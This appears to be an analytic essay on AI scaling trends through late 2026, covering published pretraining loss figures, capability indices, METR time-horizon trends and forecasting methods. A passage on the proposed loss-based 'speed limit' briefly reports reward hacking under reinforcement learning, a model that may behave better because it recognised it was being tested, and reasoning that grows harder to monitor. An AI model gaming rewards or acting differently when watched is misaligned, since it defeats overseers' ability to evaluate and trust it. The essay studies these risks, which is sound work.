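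Small changes in procedure can also change the shape of the curve. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean trend in one study but a curve that rose and fell in another with fewer answer choices. On a test of conversational question answering, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss on computer code instead of web text.

Some of the irregularity may come from poorly tuned models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried only four combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law for the loss. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to the settings. Lourie and colleagues also rely on other researchers' finding that models with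 equal loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data, which is consistent with Du's experiments. So a lower loss is good evidence of greater ability within one data set but much weaker evidence across data sets.

### What a plateau on one test implies

A score that levels off near a test's maximum gives almost no information about whether ability has levelled off. While MMLU scores had almost no room to rise, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

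A plateau well below the maximum score is more informative, but it is evidence only about the limits of whatever was being changed at the time, not of language models in general. On Word in Context, models from small to very large did no better than chance, but a still larger one beat it. On MMLU-Pro, better post-training did little to raise the score attainable with a given amount of compute, while larger base models kept scoring higher. In mathematics, 13-billion-parameter models seemed far too small to do well until methods improved.

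The same caution applies to a steep climb. Raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% adds 25 points to the score on the ten-step task, but the model has not improved in a new way. A forecaster who extends the climb will soon reach the maximum score.

Better evidence of a general plateau would be scores on many unsaturated tests flattening together while developers kept increasing compute and improving their methods. Zhang's team found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores across its six benchmarks, and that only one of them rose clearly with pretraining compute. If that factor stopped rising on unsaturated tests, it would be much stronger evidence than a flat line on any single test. It would still apply only to the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Lee points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, while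 much real work has shifting goals and disputed results. Ability at such work could level off or keep improving without changing any of these curves.

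## What the published loss figures of 2022 to 2026 show

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once their scores approach the maximum, but a developer can measure pretraining loss on the same text for generation after generation of models. For years the leading companies kept those measurements secret. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards. On December 4 Kaplan replied with Anthropic's, from Claude 1 onwards, together with capability scores for many of the same models. Outsiders can now check how closely falls in loss matched gains in ability at both companies.

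### Two series on two scales

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In the table below, the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are rounded figures from Pachocki's essay, and the rest are chart values that 凤凰网 lists. The fourth column gives the probability that a model would have to assign to every correct token to get the listed loss, assuming natural logarithms.

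The last column gives the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by the consultancy abstatisticalconsulting, says that the AECI uses Epoch AI's method and adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Epoch AI says that the index values mean nothing in themselves but that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

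| OpenAI model | Year | Loss | Equivalent probability of the correct token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

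Anthropic's series includes three models that the company uses internally and has not released.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
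| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but that does not mean Claude predicts text three times as well, because the companies use different test texts and some text is much easier to predict. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company splits the file into 1,000 tokens, it reports a loss of 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 800 longer tokens, it reports 1.00. A company that divides by bytes instead reports 0.20 per byte.

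Companies can compare their models' losses when they use the same test and token list. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got a loss of 0.819. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggests that companies report bits per byte in future, which removes the effect of the token list but still requires a common text.

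The scores in the AECI column are also more comparable within a company than between companies, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models as the public can use them.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's scale, where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. OpenAI got most of this gain from reinforcement learning and from letting the models reason before answering. Similarly, Anthropic's scores rose by more than 10 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet through 3.6 to 3.7, while the loss stayed at 0.279.

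GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. This is the most quoted pair in the data, but it compares a model without reasoning training to one that had a lot of it. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had not trained either model to reason at length. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points more. A better base therefore raised the score even in GPT-4.5, which had disappointed many users, but by less than reasoning training did on a base that hardly changed.

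Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which was 14 months older. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 on its public index, while GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's version. Fable 5 scores higher on Anthropic's index (169.9) than on the public one (162.5), so converting GPT-5.5 Pro's score to Anthropic's index would probably widen the gap.

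### When loss and scores moved together

Unlike the three Sonnets, the Claude models of 2026 rank in nearly the same order by loss as by score. Seven of them have both figures, and the only exception is the unreleased August model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. In a straight-line fit to the seven, the score rises about 5.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss.

That line must overstate how much the lower loss contributed, because Anthropic was improving its post-training during the same months. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are a closer comparison because 凤凰网 reports that they went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2 had a loss 0.006 lower and scored 2 points higher, or about 3.3 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. This is close to the experiment missing from Pachocki's essay, which would give several base models the same post-training. But it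 is a single pair, and 2 points is less than the uncertainty that Epoch AI reports for its own scores of recent models.

Both rates leave much of the rise in scores unexplained. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 and its score rose by 29.4 points. The fall in loss accounts for 16 of those points at the steeper rate and about 10 at the gentler one, or between a third and a little over half of the rise. This is compatible with Ivanov's estimate that open-weight models made about half of their progress without any fall in perplexity.

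Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can make that forecast for its next model because it knows its own post-training methods, but an outsider who sees only the loss cannot, as the Sonnets show.

### The bend in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. At the new pace, the gap of 0.029 between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra equals a little over two months of progress.

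A bend fitted to about a dozen points has a wide margin of error. 凤凰网 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times and reports METR's more important finding, that the capability index did not accelerate nearly as much.

The index had accelerated earlier, when the loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew 90% faster than before. It links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. As nostalgebraist observed, OpenAI's scores sped up only that one time. If OpenAI's steep fall in loss had translated directly into higher test scores, the scores should have sped up again in 2026.

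The first table gives the same impression. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in 11 months, about 24 a year, while the loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to Astra in November 2026, they gained 27.4 points in 19 months, about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141.

Several things could explain this mismatch without lower loss being worthless. Gains from reasoning training may have shrunk as gains from pretraining returned, so the total kept rising at about the same rate. Developers may also need time to draw out what a new base model can do. The index may miss the abilities that improved most, since it scores exams and set tasks, while Pachocki cares about solutions to open problems in mathematics. Or loss may have only a weak effect on ability. To test the first two explanations, OpenAI would need to post-train an old and a new base model in the same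 way.

Anthropic's loss curve has no comparable bend, at least among its released models. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview the loss fell by 0.063 in about three years, or 0.020 a year, and from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by 0.013, or no more than about 0.03 a year. The sharp downward turn that 凤凰网 describes in 2026 appears only if the unreleased models are included. By November the best of them had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. Comparing an internal model of 2026 with public models of earlier years makes recent progress look faster than it was, because the internal model is always ahead. The unreleased August model, for example, had already almost reached the loss of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. The loss does fall quickly across the three unreleased models, by 0.013 in about three months, but that is a very short period from which to infer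 a trend.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute. A company can buy more compute whenever it has the money, but it cannot schedule discoveries.

The 2020 scaling law gives a rough test of how unusual the new pace is. The estimates Ord cites imply that effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, grows about 12-fold a year. Under the law, that growth should lower a loss of 0.90 by about 0.105 in a year, or by about 0.13 using Epoch AI's newer, higher estimate of progress in methods. OpenAI's pace of 0.156 in 2026 is somewhat above this range, and the earlier pace of 0.022 is far below it.

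The slow years are therefore harder to explain. Much of the slowness probably came from OpenAI's choice of which models to build. In 2024 and 2025 it built base models that it could afford to train and run for hundreds of millions of users, and put its effort into reasoning. When it built a larger one, GPT-4.5, the loss went down. Over the four years from GPT-3.5 to Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, a little more than half of what the law predicts. By this estimate, the rapid progress of 2026 partly made up for the slow years. The calculation is crude, because Kaplan's team measured the exponent on small models and web text, and OpenAI's test is code.

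Research could have produced the same delay. Gundlach and his colleagues found that the most valuable innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. If OpenAI's researchers found such methods during the years of small base models, the benefit would have appeared only when the company returned to large runs. Renewed spending and earlier research would then both have lowered the loss, and nobody could tell from the loss alone how much each contributed.

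Help from AI is harder to fit to the dates. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of only its most recent models, which cannot explain a bend in February. AI assistance should also have affected both companies, yet the loss of Anthropic's released models shows nothing like OpenAI's sevenfold change of pace. METR did conclude that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent speed-up in capability at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot examine the basis for this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very unsure about it.

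Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. He also passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in the token list, which grew from about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger list tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well.

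If the new token list cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens (the real figure may be smaller), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old list, a real improvement on GPT-4 that does not appear in the published series. Loss would have fallen faster in the early years, and the acceleration would shrink from a factor of seven to perhaps three or four. The list changed in 2024, so the change could not have caused the drop in loss in 2026.

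A small test set could also affect the later years, because researchers who repeatedly check the same code to choose between methods will end up favouring methods that happen to suit it. OpenAI relies on this number more than any other to judge its pretraining. Microsoft's 0.819 is some evidence against this being the main cause, because a different company's model also had a loss far below GPT-4's. Artefacts seem more likely to have exaggerated the bend than to have created it.

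### Perplexity as a yardstick

Both companies published their figures as part of an argument over how to slow AI development. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a set milestone. The argument bears on scaling because each side had to say what loss does and does not measure.

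Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. Companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. He adds in a footnote that the choice of text can mislead even within one company. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from text that makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

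The loss curve is hard to interpret mainly because the floor is unknown. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If OpenAI's loss levelled off at 0.70 in 2027, someone who accepts his view could say that the models were close to the floor and improving faster than ever, while a sceptic could say that pretraining had stopped producing much improvement. Both explanations would fit the same loss curve, so only tests of ability could decide between them.

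Kaplan's main objection is that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit set between GPT-4.5's loss and o3's would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reports.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse than it is with almost no downside. They could change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or train a text diffusion model, which does not minimise next-token loss at all. They could also leave the test text in a format the model has rarely seen. Reinforcement learning afterwards could still make the finished model fully capable, and no customer pays for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. The loss figures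 published so far predate any limit, so developers had no such reason to raise them. But Kaplan's examples also show that two equally good base models can differ in loss for reasons unrelated to data or size.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and perhaps towards moving some next-token training into the later stage. He considers this more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intense training on even one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score. In support, he published automated audit scores for misaligned behaviour in four models that Anthropic post-trained in the same batch. The scores, where lower is better, fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus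 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This would be an unusual benefit of scale, a better grasp of what the developers intended rather than a higher exam score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audits because it knew what they were. Kaplan also concedes OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI speeds up AI research.

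### What the figures can say about pretraining alone

Neither company published the number of training tokens, the number of parameters or the compute behind each loss, so the two series show how much pretraining improved but not why. More text, a larger model, cleaner data and a better network design can all lower the loss. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests that size was not the only cause.

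The missing inputs also prevent outsiders from testing the scaling law on leading models, although they can come close with GPT-4.5. If its scale-up over GPT-4 was only tenfold, as Gwern thought possible, the power law predicts a loss about 10% lower. The published loss is only about 4% lower, which looks like the kind of shortfall that Gwern had said would be real news. But if the new token list cut the code into 5% fewer tokens, the true improvement was nearly 9%, and the law almost held. Whether the largest training run of its day met expectations therefore depends on a correction too small to notice on the graph, and any conclusion would still be provisional without the compute figure.

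Pretraining clearly still improves models. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by 16% between o3 and Astra, on the same text and apparently with the same token list. The flat stretch in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 now seems to have been a period when OpenAI made progress mostly by building on base models of similar quality. Before Astra's result, it looked like good evidence that pretraining had reached its limit.

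How long the new pace will last depends on which explanation is right. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's released models will reach that range in five or six months if their loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, but would need three to four years at the rate of 2022 to 2025. The faster forecast holds only if the gains of 2026 repeat, and OpenAI cannot repeat any that came from catching up on postponed research and spending.

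## Extrapolating capability over time: exponential or levelling off

Forecasters rarely know a leading model's loss or the compute behind it, so most extend a chart of ability against release date. The best-known chart, from METR, plots each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that if the trend continued, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month.

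### How METR builds the trend line

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires skilled contractors, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The task set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis, reports that about four people usually attempted each task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings.

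Each model then attempts every task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures of each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

- p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people a time t.
- h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half.
- β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

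In the original paper, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that β, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

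Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the models that led the field and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in h. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the regular growth isn't built into the estimates. But the line's only input is the date, which stands in for everything that changed over the years, including data, model size, compute and methods.

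### Why a good fit to the past cannot settle the matter

An S-shaped horizon curve has the formula

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t is now the date, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the bend, or inflection point, at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and starts to slow. Long before the bend, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to h ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀)). That is an ordinary exponential. The table follows the two curves through the bend, measuring time in early doubling periods.

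| Doubling periods before or after the bend | Exponential, as a share of K | S-curve, as a share of K | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 before | 3.1% | 3.0% | 1.03 |
| 3 before | 12.5% | 11.1% | 1.13 |
| 1 before | 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| At the bend | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 1 after | 200% | 67% | 3 |
| 3 after | 800% | 89% | 9 |

The measurements are too rough to detect the early differences between the two curves. In a January note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa warned that the time horizon is not precise. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The typical error is about a factor of two in each direction, which is as large as the gap between the two curves at the bend. Pooling many models helps a little, but most of them are old and fall where the two curves overlap.

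An S-curve's ceiling is even harder to estimate than its bend. Suppose an exponential puts today's horizon at 5 hours. An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 100 hours would put it at 4.8 hours, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours at just under 5. The ceilings differ tenfold, but the evidence for choosing between them is a 13-minute difference in today's horizon.

METR gives this instability as one reason for not fitting an S-curve, and adds that it has seen no slowdown. That is a good reason not to announce a ceiling, but it is weak evidence about whether one exists. The data don't establish that growth will stay exponential either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis posted online, fitted a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a levelling-off curve to ability, measured on a scale where a straight line means an exponentially growing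 horizon. All four fitted about equally well. Extrapolating the straight line gave a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while the quadratic gave one between July 2028 and March 2032.

### A curve with its bend in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, made the most explicit case for levelling off. It fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve would fall far in the future, but this fit placed it on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

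Most of the difference comes from how the two teams measured error. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so missing a two-minute horizon by half counted as much as missing a two-hour horizon by half. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, so the few models from 2025 outweighed all the earlier ones. Their horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month, which resembles the middle of an S-curve. By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve had an error of 27 and METR's exponential 340. They warn that the comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was fitted to a different target, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

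The fitted curve also implies that the time horizon can't rise much above four and a half hours. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, and this one did so two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

Their second model gives a reason for expecting a plateau. It multiplies two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" covers pretraining and ordinary post-training, while "reasoning" covers chain-of-thought training and counts only for models that have had it. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the γ terms are fitted constants. The base curve began to flatten in November 2024, and the model projected that the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026. On this account, ability grew exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size. Base models then levelled off because further scaling cost too much,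 but reasoning training came in time to keep overall growth exponential. Growth would end without another breakthrough of the same size.

They also proved a theorem about why such a sequence can look exponential. If ability is a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced bends, it grows exponentially before the first bend, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all afterwards. The growth rate in this simplified version is roughly the number of components that have not bent yet, so it can only fall. The theory can explain accelerating growth only by adding a new component that starts from almost nothing, as reasoning does in the fitted model.

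### What the next ten months brought

The S-curve failed almost at once. In December 2025, METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper's data did not include, but that estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with the ceiling. On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Lee reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for that model, so even the bottom of the range was above the implied ceiling.

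The two-part model held up a little longer, because its projection matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened only afterwards. But by November, METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours and their doubling time at about 3.6 months.

METR's own exponential also underestimated growth. Doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in February 2025 gives a little under seven hours by late November 2026, but the measured figure is 27 hours, about four times as long.

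Some of this gap may come from a change in the tasks used to measure the models. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that models had nearly exhausted the early-2026 task set by the time it was a month old, and in May it marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable. The November report uses new and harder tasks. An earlier change of tasks also affected the estimates. When METR (2026) replaced its first set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly moved. The revised set contained 31 long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of them. A horizon of 27 hours on one set is therefore not directly comparable with one of 50 minutes on another. But only a very large distortion could explain the difference between 27 hours and the four and a half that the S-curve allowed.

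Ge and colleagues said that they wanted to offer a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and that new breakthroughs could keep growth going. Such a breakthrough could explain continued growth, perhaps the return to large pretraining runs or the use of AI in research. But a theory that allows another S-curve whenever growth continues cannot be disproved, and it would help forecasters only if it predicted the next S-curve.

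### Speed-ups in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI found that its Capabilities Index has grown 90% faster since April 2024, which is in line with the November horizons. The growth of METR's horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. The index does not grow exponentially, but this is mostly because it uses different units. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five index points, so a straight line on the index and an exponential in the horizon describe similar progress.

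The scores of some models that led when they came out show how uneven the rise has been.

| Model | Release | Index score | Gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 13 |

Eight months before o1, extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo would have led to a forecast of no growth. That forecast would have had little support, since Epoch AI's range for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133. Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, a pace of about 15 points a year since Gemini 3 Pro. Growth since the first reasoning models looks more like a burst followed by a steady climb than an accelerating curve.

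METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main evidence for a further speed-up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and found that scores on its internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They judged overall that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty.

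Several things could make 1.9 too high. METR says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic had not released. The system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest of them, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. In Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company.

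Nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, that each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reasoning RL. If that is right, Anthropic's speed-up of 1.9 times will not repeat. Naam similarly says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. METR says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the faster pace now.

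If AI assistance caused the upward bend, better models should speed up research further and the line should bend upwards again. If reasoning RL caused it, the line should stay straight and eventually flatten as RL gets expensive. OpenAI's record so far favours nostalgebraist, because its researchers also rely heavily on AI and its scores show no second bend. The strongest evidence for AI assistance is what METR saw but could not publish. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

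### What the horizon leaves out

The trend could be real and still mislead, because task length may not track difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for a model, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for models than tasks that take people 3 minutes. The jump from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

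GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, so models crossed the flat stretch during 2024 and early 2025, and part of the growth in that period took little gain in ability. The doublings since then have taken larger gains, which makes the recent pace more impressive. But a second flat stretch could exist among tasks of 20 or 100 hours, where METR has few timings, and horizons would then rise quickly without much gain in ability.

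The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to several differences that METR had itself listed. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model never has to deal with other agents, limited resources seldom matter, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the people who set the times were few and unrepresentative. METR concedes a good part of this. It likens its timings to those of a new hire rather than an experienced employee who knows the project, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks.

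Marcus's objection that reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and coding applies here too, since METR's tasks come largely from those fields. In its November update, METR also tried some tasks from outside them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR says that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score too.

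Naam compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. By his reading, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's contractors lack the context of a specialist, who may work up to ten times faster, but that explains only part of the gap. The conversion may explain some of the rest. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 27 hours that METR measured, it is about five and a half hours, which is 20 times Naam's figure for OpenAI rather than 33.

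Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the trend. The source of his data, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives a more cheerful summary of its own figures. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both descriptions can be right. Putting the two success rates for each month into METR's formula, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives these rough horizons:

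| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only slightly better at finishing short ones reliably. Two data points per month are not much to fit a curve to, and the short end is extrapolated, though the result is close to Naam's figure. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the progress.

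The data from OpenAI do not show a plateau, but they show far lower ability in real research than on the benchmark, and the rate of improvement depends on how much reliability the user needs. Success rates also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

### Forecasting from compute

Compute would be a better basis for forecasts than the calendar if it explained the trend, because companies plan their data centres years ahead. The link is easy to write down. If training compute doubles every six months, as Epoch AI's estimate of fourfold growth a year implies, and horizons double every seven, then

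horizon ∝ compute^(6/7)

and ten times the compute brings a horizon about seven times as long. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months and the same growth in compute, the exponent is about 1.7, and ten times the compute goes with a horizon 46 times as long. A forecaster who fitted the first exponent in 2025 would have been badly wrong by late 2026 even with perfect knowledge of the compute.

The exponent is unstable because it mixes the effect of compute with the effects of better methods and the passage of time. All three advanced together, so a fit to their joint history attributes every gain to compute. Their effects can be separated only when one changes pace and the others don't. METR's assessment is the clearest such case for one company. Capability growth sped up but the growth of training compute did not, so something else must have driven the change.

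That finding covers only training compute, not the compute companies use for the rest of their research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Total compute may predict capability better than training compute does, but outsiders can't check because no leading developer publishes a breakdown of its compute by use alongside its models' scores.

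Without those figures, compute trends support only the forecast that capability will probably keep rising while spending on compute and research does. They can't be used to predict when models will reach a particular time horizon, and ability could keep rising even if training compute levelled off. A straight line through recent scores has been the better guide over a few months. Over 21 months, METR's original line was off by a factor of four, and the S-curve by more.
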